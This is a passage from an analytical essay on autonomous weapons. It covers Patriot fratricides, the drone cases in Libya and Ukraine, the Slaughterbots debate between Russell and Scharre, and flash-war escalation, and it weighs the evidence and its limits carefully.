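Scharre uses these accidents in his argument about weapons with much more autonomy. He measures the danger of such a weapon by the damage it could do after it starts to go wrong and before a person regains control. That damage depends on the weapon's firepower, speed and range, and on how quickly someone notices the problem.

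He compares three weapons that could all use the same faulty sensor to find radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong target. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one target. A hypothetical drone that carried several missiles and needed no human approval to fire could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. In a crisis, even one such mistake might start a war.

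Scharre's second point is that all weapons of the same type run the same software, so they all share its flaws. People make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. The Patriots offer some evidence for both claims, since false tracks appeared at batteries in several places, while officers looking at similar symbols on the same night made different decisions.

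### Whether people would do better

Friendly fire long predates computers. On the day the Tornado was lost, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004), investigators blamed factors including poor communications and a changing battle plan, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately given what they knew. If automation lowers the overall rate of such mistakes, more people will die if militaries refuse it. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, argues that the commonly feared problems pose little real risk of friendly fire or civilian deaths, partly because militaries use weapons within a larger process that has other checks. Even Hawley accepts that a high degree of automation is needed against a large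 salvo of missiles.

This is a good argument about averages, but Scharre is concerned with the worst case. Suppose 1,000 crews each independently have a 1 per cent chance of firing at a friend each day. That gives about ten wrongful shots a day and hardly ever more than twenty. Now replace them with 1,000 identical machines that never err except on one day in 200, when a shared flaw makes all of them fire at friends. The average falls to five wrongful shots a day, but on the bad day there are 1,000. A military could reasonably prefer the crews. The other checks that CNA relies on were also present in Iraq, and several of them failed at once when a Patriot shot down the Tornado.

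After the second shoot-down, the US Air Force took away the Patriots' authority to fire without its permission. This made another accident less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Hawley says the change effectively took the Patriot out of combat, and that luckily Iraq had no more missiles to fire at it. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

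### The comparison with self-driving cars

Militaries publish little about how their automated weapons fail. Mary Cummings, in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), therefore turns to self-driving cars, whose operators have to report crashes to the US government. Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former Navy fighter pilot, sorts crashes in California in 2023 by their apparent cause:

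| Cause | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection of an obstacle | 50% |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% |
| Missed detection | 10% |
| Planning mistake | 7% |

In the largest group of self-driving car crashes, the car brakes hard for something that does not exist and the driver behind runs into it. Patriot batteries in Iraq made the same kind of error when they detected missiles that were not there, but an air-defence battery responds to a false detection by firing. Cummings writes that developers had expected only the two rarest types of crash and discovered the other two once the cars were on real roads.

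Her percentages measure how the cars crash, so they cannot be used to tell whether the cars crash more often than human drivers. Her case against putting generative AI into weapons is also partly out of date, because she cites tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023. The finding about unexpected failures is more useful here because it does not depend on which model a weapon uses.

Cummings opposes a ban as impractical because the same AI has so many civilian uses. She wants governments to build physical test ranges and to have people certify a weapon before anyone uses it, since weapons move too fast for meaningful oversight afterwards. The Patriot's history supports her distrust of simulation. Riggs watched a trainer from Raytheon, the manufacturer, explain that he could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for practice. But a battery in Jordan had already seen false missile tracks before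 the invasion, according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, and nobody had warned the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

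## Drones that choose their own targets in Libya and Ukraine

Most of the evidence that drones chose their own targets in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine since 2024 is wreckage or accounts from combatants and drone makers. Outsiders have not been able to question the operators and learn which mode each drone was in, as investigators could with the crews after the Patriot shootdowns.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

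In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts published a 548-page report on the civil war in Libya. One paragraph concerns an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, in which the UN-backed government used Turkish weapons to drive back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. Rešlová's case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage. The panel wrote that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that dives on its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself with its camera. The panel wrote that it was programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this capability "fire, forget and find".

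The panel named two kinds of aircraft, joined by "or", so it did not establish which kind hit anyone. Its remark about programming describes what the Kargu-2 could do. Even if the drone could attack without a data link, it may still have had one, and a person may have used it to choose the target.

The panel also did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase refers to the Pantsir air-defence systems that Haftar's side lost. James Vincent of The Verge took it to mean Haftar's troops in one of the more careful articles about the report, which Rešlová also reprints. The government's forces were also firing howitzers and rockets, which makes it harder to attribute a death to a particular drone.

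UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* credits the analyst Zachary Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling with the first press reports of the story, in May 2021. Kallenborn wrote that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be a historic first. Other outlets kept this caveat in their articles but gave it much less prominence in their headlines. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) acknowledges that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died. Connecticut Public (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also note that the panel had not explicitly reported a death.

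Experts disagreed about what the paragraph implied. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but saw no proof that it had. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Yet STM had advertised the drone's on-board machine learning for use against vehicles and people. Neither statement settles the matter, because STM wanted to sell the drone before the report and protect its reputation afterward, so McDonald's reading is the safest.

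Even a confirmed attack would have been a first only in a narrow sense, because the Harpy has been able to find and attack radars by itself for decades. Kallenborn replies that the Harpy reacts to radar emissions, and a child walking down the street does not carry a powerful radar. Software that recognises people by their appearance could mistake the child for a soldier.

### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

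Most of the autonomy in use in Ukraine is more limited. With terminal guidance, which soldiers also call target lock, software takes over only at the end of the flight. HuffPost's Spanish-language *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes how the pilot watches the drone's video, recognises a target such as a truck, and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks the truck from one camera image to the next and steers towards it. If jamming cuts the video or the command link, the drone continues and hits the marked truck.

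A drone's link to its pilot can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy, connects through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite shortly before impact.

The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, says the software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engine or control surfaces accordingly. It does not understand the situation as an operator does, so if men beside a targeted truck raise their hands after the drone has lost contact with its operator, the attack will go ahead.

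A drone with only target lock, like a fire-and-forget missile, is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. A searching drone could have the same body, camera and computer, but it starts with an area and a category of target. Suppose three trucks are on a road, and one is carrying wounded people. A pilot with target lock decides which truck to hit and can spare the one with the wounded. A soldier who launches a searching drone may not know any trucks are there, and the software picks whichever one best fits its training.

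### Why jamming leads from one to the other

Terminal guidance works only if the link lasts until the pilot has seen the target. If a drone flying at 30 metres per second loses its link 600 metres from the target, the software has to steer for 20 seconds towards something the pilot has already marked. If the link fails 9 kilometres away, the drone flies alone for five minutes, and the pilot has probably not seen anything to mark.

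When a drone loses its control link, its owner can abandon the attack, send the drone to fixed coordinates or let it search for a target. Fixed coordinates are useless against a truck that has driven off, and reaching them requires navigation, which is harder because both armies jam satellite positioning. Engineers have partly solved the navigation problem by having drones compare the ground below with stored satellite pictures. Software has thus taken over the steering once done over the link, then the navigation, and the choice of target is next.

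Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, came close to using drones that choose their own targets. Trucks secretly carried the drones to positions near the bases, and Ukraine claimed hits on 41 aircraft. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. People had chosen the bases and routes, but once a drone lost its signal, its software apparently had to recognise the aircraft.

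Jamming is one reason to make drones more autonomous, since a drone that never uses a radio can't be jammed. Two other reasons are that each side hunts the other's drone pilots, and that Ukraine, which has the smaller army, wants one person to direct many drones.

Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, although the cable limits how far they can fly. Armies also have reasons to hesitate about autonomous drones. One expert told UNN that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself might malfunction and threaten friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target's area for some time and to leave only the search to the machine. A drone that carries out that search by itself may already be an autonomous weapon under the definitions used in Geneva.

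### What people have documented in Ukraine

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, says that every system in use keeps a person substantially involved, above all in choosing the target. But an expert quoted by UNN sees AI used for "target selection and recognition" practically every time Ukrainian units show their drones hitting Russian supplies at long range. The two men may mean different things by "selection", a word central to the legal definitions.

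In a 2025 report, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the middle of those ranges, an army needs nearly seven drones for each hit without the guidance and fewer than one and a half with it. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because manufacturers and military units hold the underlying data, but even a much smaller gain would explain why both armies want the technology. At about the same time, she told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield.

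By January 2026 both sides were using drones that could sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*. That March, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described the Bumblebee, a drone made by Swift Beat, which belongs to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that the drone's software can recognise a target from a stored collection, lock on and finish the attack, with or without a pilot. This does not show how often anyone flies it without a pilot.

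A stronger claim appeared on 10 June 2026, when *New Scientist* published an account of a secret Ukrainian test two years earlier. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the source was a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who described drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The test used ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar, set to what the Ukrainians called "Terminator mode". "Everything it sees will be killed," said the drone maker, Kokhanovskyy, according to Tom's Hardware. He also said that the drones had no connection to anyone and sent back no video. The Ukrainians inferred from later reconnaissance that the drones had killed Russian soldiers, so nobody watched a drone choose a soldier and attack him.

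Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly treats the story as unconfirmed. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. Both rely on one manufacturer's recollection. As with Libya, retellings dropped the caveat that the story was unconfirmed.

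### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a nearby wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks.

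They had several reasons. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model, and flew in a group of about six that emitted no radio signals. Molniyas recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They also contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can process video. The data on one module was not encrypted, so the experts could view the terrain pictures stored on it and examine code that, they said, showed which objects the drone was trained to attack.

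The code is much better evidence than the missing antenna or the Nvidia chip, because a drone that only follows a route has no use for a list of objects to attack. Antena 3's Romanian-language *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* notes that a drone without an antenna might follow a programmed route, but adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. However, the chip could have been there for navigation. Russia's V2U drone uses the same chip partly to compare the ground with stored pictures, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, and Ukrainian intelligence also found one in a cruise missile.

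Nvidia confirmed to the newspaper that photographs from two other drones showed its product. But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the experts who interpreted the code were from a country at war with Russia. Their explanation fits the evidence better than any alternative, though it still needs independent confirmation. Bondar said that if the findings hold, the attack is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita's Polish-language article *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* includes the same condition.

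Even if the Ukrainian account is right, the machine did not decide to kill three people. The software was apparently looking for the petrol station's tanks, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building on the way. The deaths may therefore have resulted from poor steering. People had also sent an explosive drone to a civilian petrol station, and a pilot who hit the tanks exactly could have killed just as many. Letting software choose the target makes it less certain where the explosion will be, and means that nobody can call off the attack on seeing a student at the pumps.

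It is unclear how widely Russia uses such drones. Three days before the strike, the Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" claimed that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to the news site DSnews. But the officials interviewed by *The New York Times* spoke of tests, which had begun in May. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said in July that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system, against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died. He offered this as reassurance, but Ukraine launched the drones, so his account is not independent.

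### Software that recommends targets

Some of the deadliest military uses of AI involve no autonomous weapons. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man, although they knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. At that speed, one officer could approve the whole list in 26 eight-hour days, including some 3,700 mistakes. The Israeli army disputed the account and described the tool as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. American forces also reportedly used software to help find targets in Iran in 2026. With such programs, a person approves each target and people carry out the attack, although the programs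 are often called autonomous weapons because the software seems to decide who dies.

### Why it is so hard to verify

Kallenborn told Vincent that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". If inspectors find a camera, a computer and an antenna in the wreckage, either a person or software could have chosen the target. If there is no antenna, they can usually rule out that a pilot was steering at the end of the flight, but they still have to work out whether the drone was searching for a target or flying to coordinates that somebody had entered.

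Video does little to establish whether a drone chose its own target. Footage of a crosshair following a truck looks the same whether a pilot or a program put the crosshair there. A drone with no link to its operator sends back no footage, and film from a second aircraft shows the explosion but not who or what selected the target.

Investigators can learn more from the drone's stored code and records if these survive the explosion and are readable. In Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainians could read the module because the Russians had not encrypted it. An army that wanted to hide what its drones do could easily encrypt future modules. Even readable code may contain both a manual and an autonomous mode, in which case only a record of that flight will show which one was on.

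Arms inspectors have long counted missiles and launchers, which are hard to hide and slow to build. But a software update can turn a drone that locks onto a target marked by a person into one that searches for its own, overnight and with no change to its hardware. Inspectors could therefore tell little about a drone from an inspection made the day before. Governments could require each drone to keep a tamper-proof record of who marked the target and when, but the army under suspicion would hold the records. A drone that explodes would also destroy its own copy unless it had already transmitted it, which requires the radio link that the enemy is trying to jam.

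## The film Slaughterbots and mass killing with small drones

The reports from Libya and Ukraine concern small numbers of drones that may have chosen their own targets. *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes from November 2017, is about what could happen if somebody launched thousands of such drones. Stuart Russell wrote the first outline, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, paid for the production.

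The film has two storylines. In one, the head of an invented arms company demonstrates on stage a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills with a small explosive charge. Russell (2022) describes the other as a series of unclaimed attacks on targets that include the US Congress and university students in several countries. Russell told Crowder (2017) of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the drones on screen are entirely computer-generated, but many of his colleagues in AI took the sales presentation for a real one. When Russell spoke at the CCW meeting in Geneva where the film premiered, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, saying that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

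The film's argument is about how many people an attack requires. An attacker with 10,000 drones has to find thousands of trained people willing to take part if every drone needs a pilot. If the drones find their own victims, a few people can launch them all, and the number of deaths depends mainly on how many drones they can buy. Computer scientists call a system scalable if adding more hardware is enough to make it do more. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) had already named scalability as the main strategic effect of autonomous weapons. Russell compares this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees.

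Autonomy matters little in a small attack. Russell told Crowder that someone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who are better at it, and that pilots become impractical only when the numbers reach tens of thousands. He thought 50 per cent reliability would be fine, because an attacker who doesn't care about failures can make up for them by using more drones. He came to see the long debate over whether machines can tell soldiers from civilians as a distraction, because it assumes a user who wants to spare civilians.

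Russell calls these drones "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction" and says they also differ from nuclear weapons in two ways. Software could pick out victims by visible characteristics, such as all the men and boys of a certain age in a city. The killing could also grow from ten people to a hundred thousand without any single step as shocking as the first use of a nuclear bomb.

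### Scharre's reply and Russell's answer

Paul Scharre, who used the Patriot accidents to warn about autonomous weapons, might have seemed a natural ally. Instead he wrote *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017), in which he called the film great propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology exists. But Mind Matters (2018) quotes his list of four other things that must be true for the plot to work:

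- governments mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

Russell and colleagues replied in January 2018 with "Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'", which the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes. On mass production, they cited the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres that a factory was already producing in quantity. This is a fair answer to doubts that governments would buy small lethal drones in bulk, but it does not show that they would buy them to massacre civilians. The Switchblade also lacks the autonomy on which the whole argument depends, because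 a soldier operates it and chooses its target.

The two sides disagreed most about defences. Scharre told Breaking Defense (*Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, 2019) that small drones are vulnerable to jamming, microwave weapons, nets, bullets and other drones, and that people will invest more in countermeasures as the threat grows. In the film, the salesman boasts that nothing can stop his product. Russell conceded to Crowder that a salesman would say that, but added that he knew of no effective countermeasure. He said defensive drones would have to be in place almost everywhere that someone might attack.

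Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, gave a better reason for worry in *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017). He pointed out that the Pentagon was developing defences for military convoys, whose guards can open fire with lasers or bullets. Police in a city centre cannot do that, and they cannot afford a million-dollar system for every square. Scharre's argument may therefore hold for armies but not for civilians in places such as street markets.

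Scharre argued that terrorists already have access to the basic technology and that governments can do nothing about it. Russell partly agrees. He told Breaking Defense that no spy agency or inspectorate could stop everyone who wants to make a few armed drones, but he wants a treaty to prevent mass production. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention nobody makes the weapons in bulk, and chemical companies have to check who is placing large orders. Without a similar treaty for drones, Russell expects them to spread as Kalashnikov rifles did. He says 75 million of those rifles are in private hands.

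Zachary Kallenborn, the analyst who helped break the Libya story, discussed this comparison with Russell on the podcast episode *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (Future of Life Institute, 2021). Kallenborn doubted that the most sophisticated systems would spread so easily, noting that rich and determined groups have done badly with advanced weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had perhaps a billion dollars in resources, yet a member who fell into a vat of what the sect believed was a deadly toxin climbed out unharmed. Russell replied that no company was selling biological weapons to Aum Shinrikyo, whereas several already sell autonomous weapons. This is his best point in the exchange, because a group that can buy a finished weapon doesn't need the skills that Aum lacked.

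A narrower ban might fit both men's premises. In 2019 Russell and a group that included opponents of a general ban discussed outlawing only autonomous weapons below a minimum size, which would let large powers keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 is a precedent, since it banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams but not artillery shells. Russell considers such a ban better than nothing, though he fears it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

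### Whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, makes the most careful case for the label that Russell uses. He first distinguishes a true swarm, in which the drones exchange information and adjust their behaviour to one another, from a crowd of drones launched together. He then identifies three features that set nuclear, chemical and biological weapons apart from others: how much harm they do, how indiscriminately they harm soldiers and civilians, and the unusual way they kill, by radiation, poison or disease.

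Armed swarms fail the third test because they kill with ordinary explosives and bullets. Kallenborn argues that they pass the first because a large enough swarm could exceed any threshold for "mass" deaths. Only swarms that choose their own targets pass the second, because their software cannot judge whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer or a wounded fighter out of the battle. At the Modern War Institute, he adds that the amount of harm depends heavily on the defences. On the podcast, he said a swarm could also magnify an error if one drone misidentified a target and passed the mistake to 10,000 others.

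Kallenborn calls these weapons inherently indiscriminate, while Russell fears them because they are selective. Both can be right, because a program may be able to sort people by apparent age or sex but not to tell who is a lawful target, and someone planning a genocide needs only the first ability.

Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have legal effects. Treaties prohibit states from placing such weapons on the seabed or in orbit, and Kallenborn wants the United States to declare that these bans cover armed autonomous swarms. Opinio Juris' *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) also argues that swarms virtually amount to such weapons, because an attacker can scale them up to thousands of units. The UN's definition includes new weapons only if they are "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb and the other weapons it names.

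Critics of the term "weapons of mass destruction" object that it lumps together weapons that differ greatly in power. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* recalls how the phrase made Iraq's supposed chemical and biological arsenal sound as frightening as a nuclear one before the 2003 invasion. Others have told Kallenborn that only nuclear weapons should be called that. He largely concedes that nuclear weapons are more destructive. He thinks a million drones might do as much harm as the Hiroshima bomb, but he cannot imagine a swarm matching the largest hydrogen bombs. In his 2020 study he also judged swarms less lethal than the traditional weapons of mass destruction, and a poor deterrent because an enemy has so many possible defences.

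One weakness of his test of harm is that ten thousand artillery shells would also exceed any threshold, yet nobody classes a shell as a weapon of mass destruction. The swarm could differ from the shells because so few people would be needed to use it. This is Russell's argument, and its validity doesn't depend on how lawyers classify the weapon.

### Drone output and prices since 2022

Scharre's first assumption now looks the weakest. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. Wall (2026) reports in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* that the defence ministry is aiming for more than 7 million in 2026. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video headset, often straight into the target. Ukraine's National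 Security and Defense Council counts more than 160 Ukrainian companies that make them. Russia produces drones on a similar scale. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024.

The price of drones has also fallen to roughly what the pessimists expected. Weaver estimated in 2017 that someone with a budget of $10 million could produce the film's drones for about $200 each. Ukrainian FPV drones cost $300 to $400 each, according to Just Security. The film's salesman claims that $25 million worth of drones could wipe out half a city. At Ukrainian prices, that would buy 62,500 to 83,000 drones. Even if each drone killed one person, they could kill half a city's population only if the city had no more than about 170,000 inhabitants.

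The war in Ukraine supports Russell's claim about manufacturing, since it shows that governments will mass-produce small, cheap drones that kill people. But governments have made these drones for use against an enemy army, and nearly all of them have pilots, so his claim about autonomy remains untested.

It also supports Scharre's argument about countermeasures. Ukraine produced 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and by early 2026 its firms could make up to 1,000 a day. According to Just Security, interceptors accounted for 70 per cent of the Shaheds, large long-range attack drones, that Ukraine brought down around Kyiv in February 2026. This figure does not show how many Shaheds reached their targets. Jamming has stopped many piloted drones, but it works less well against drones that need no radio link.

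Two official Ukrainian figures give a very rough success rate for small drones. The army was due to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). For that year, the defence minister claimed 819,737 successful strikes confirmed on video, and more than 240,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously injured (Kyiv Post, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*). Dividing strikes by drones gives 27 per cent. The true rate for FPV drones could be lower, because the strikes include those by reusable bomber drones, or higher, because some of the 3 million were still in storage or had gone to training. The failures include drones lost to jamming, gunfire, bad weather and faulty parts, but the figures do not separate these causes.

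### How many people an attack might kill

A simple formula shows what the disagreement over defences is worth:

deaths = drones × share that gets through × share of those that kills someone

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 drones, and half of those that get through kill one person each. Both numbers are assumptions, and only the middle term changes in this table:

| Share that gets through | Deaths |
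|---|---|
| 80% | 4,000 |
| 25% | 1,250 |
| 5% | 250 |
| 1% | 50 |

The top row uses the upper end of Kateryna Bondar's estimate for drones with autonomous guidance at the front in Ukraine. The second row is close to the 27 per cent above, and the last two represent defences that stop almost every drone. Depending on the success rate, an attacker with the same weapons and budget kills either more people than died on 11 September 2001 or about as many as a large bomb on a train would. To make up for a fall in the success rate from 80 per cent to 1 per cent, the attacker would need 800,000 drones.

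Half may also be too high for the last term. Ukraine's figures imply about 0.3 soldiers killed or seriously injured per successful strike, though many strikes were on vehicles and equipment, and soldiers under fire, unlike shoppers, take cover. The formula also does not account for several drones targeting the same person. And it keeps the share of drones that get through constant. A net over a street works against any number of drones, but interceptors run out, so a large attack on a place that relies on them could do more damage than the formula predicts.

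### What nobody has demonstrated

No one knows what share of drones would reach their targets in a city. The Ukrainian rates come from a front line where both armies expect drones every hour, whereas most cities lack the jammers, interceptors and warning those armies have. Scharre's confidence in defences and Russell's doubts about them both go beyond this evidence.

No one has publicly shown that thousands of drones can find and recognise chosen people in a crowd. Russell told Crowder in 2017 that a wartime crash programme could produce the film's weapon in under two years. Just over three years later, on the podcast, he wondered why the publicly known technology had not advanced further. He knew of demonstrations with up to about 250 drones, which did little more than fly in formation. The closest thing since then to the film's weapon is the unconfirmed Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, which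 involved only ten drones.

There is even less evidence about terrorists. In his 2020 study, Kallenborn knew of no non-state group with a true swarm. He found, however, that the Islamic State had carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul, and that a group in Syria had sent 13 home-made drones against two Russian bases in January 2018. Government forces carried out all the attacks in Libya and Ukraine that may have involved target-selecting drones. This fits Russell's view that a group with a few dozen drones does not need autonomy, but it also means that his scenario of a massacre by a non-state group has no precedent.

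The scenario also requires someone to sell such drones, or lose track of them, in large numbers. Ukraine's manufacturers could already make more than 8 million FPV drones a year at the start of 2026, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). They now supply an army that uses all the drones it can get, but when the war ends, more than 160 companies will be looking for other buyers.

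## War games in which automated systems escalate a crisis

Unlike the deliberate attacks in *Slaughterbots*, a "flash war" could start without anyone wanting one. Two automated forces would fight a battle that neither government had ordered, reacting to each other faster than people could step in. Paul Scharre, who has done much to popularise the idea, compares it to the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

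On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to American regulators, the program kept its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and almost immediately sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The Dow Jones index fell as much as 9 per cent on the day but regained most of that before the close. Economists still argue about how much the one large order mattered.

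### How a flash war would start

Suppose two navies, Red and Blue, patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats and drones. A flash war between them might go like this:

1. Each navy programs its boats to answer certain acts, such as jamming, without asking anyone, because a slow answer could cost it the boat.
2. A Blue drone misreads a sensor and jams a Red boat that was only passing.
3. The Red boat treats the jamming as the start of an attack and shoots the drone down.
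4. Blue's other systems detect a real attack and fire on every Red boat in range.
5. When the commanders look at their screens, both navies have lost vessels, and each has accurate records of the other side firing on it.

The first mistake could be as small as the false tracks that Patriot crews saw in Iraq. What happens next depends on how strong each response is compared with the act that provoked it. If every response is r times as strong as the one before, an incident of size S0 grows after n responses to:

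S = S0 × r^n

With a response every five seconds, there are 24 responses in the two minutes a commander might need to understand the situation. If r is 0.8, the incident fades to less than 1 per cent of its original size in that time. If r is 1.1, it grows to about ten times its original size, and if r is 1.5, to nearly 17,000 times, though the boats would run out of ammunition first. These numbers are invented, but they show that speed alone does not make a conflict grow. Fast machines would settle an incident before anyone noticed it if their rules made each response weaker than the last, but if the rules made each response stronger, speed would take away the time people need to correct them.

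### Where the comparison with the stock market fails

The flash crash ended because the Chicago exchange could halt trading. Its software stopped trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two enemies have no shared authority that can halt them both, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Either navy could program its own boats to pause, but an enemy that learned of the pause could attack during it. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that nobody has a good answer to how to end a war that happens at superhuman speed.

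The comparison also exaggerates how fast a war can unfold. Trades take a fraction of a second, but ships and missiles take time to travel. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, whether a person or a program launched it. Machine speed therefore matters most in jamming, cyber attacks, laser weapons and fights at close range. A short automated exchange could still lead to a slower and larger war, for instance if malicious software spread to computers used for nuclear command and the other side saw this as preparation for a first strike.

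Some analysts want rules for encounters between autonomous military systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests an agreement on incidents between such systems, similar to the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed for their warships in 1972. CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about American and Chinese drones and uncrewed vessels. According to Breaking Defense, the participants thought the United States should take the lead on rules for avoiding collisions even if China does not agree to them.

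Blue can end an escalation by answering with less force than it receives, even if Red answers with more. If Red answers every act with 1.5 times the force and Blue with 0.6 times, each round multiplies the force by 0.9 and the incident dies down. Blue loses more boats along the way, so a navy might refuse to adopt this policy.

### RAND's game of 2020

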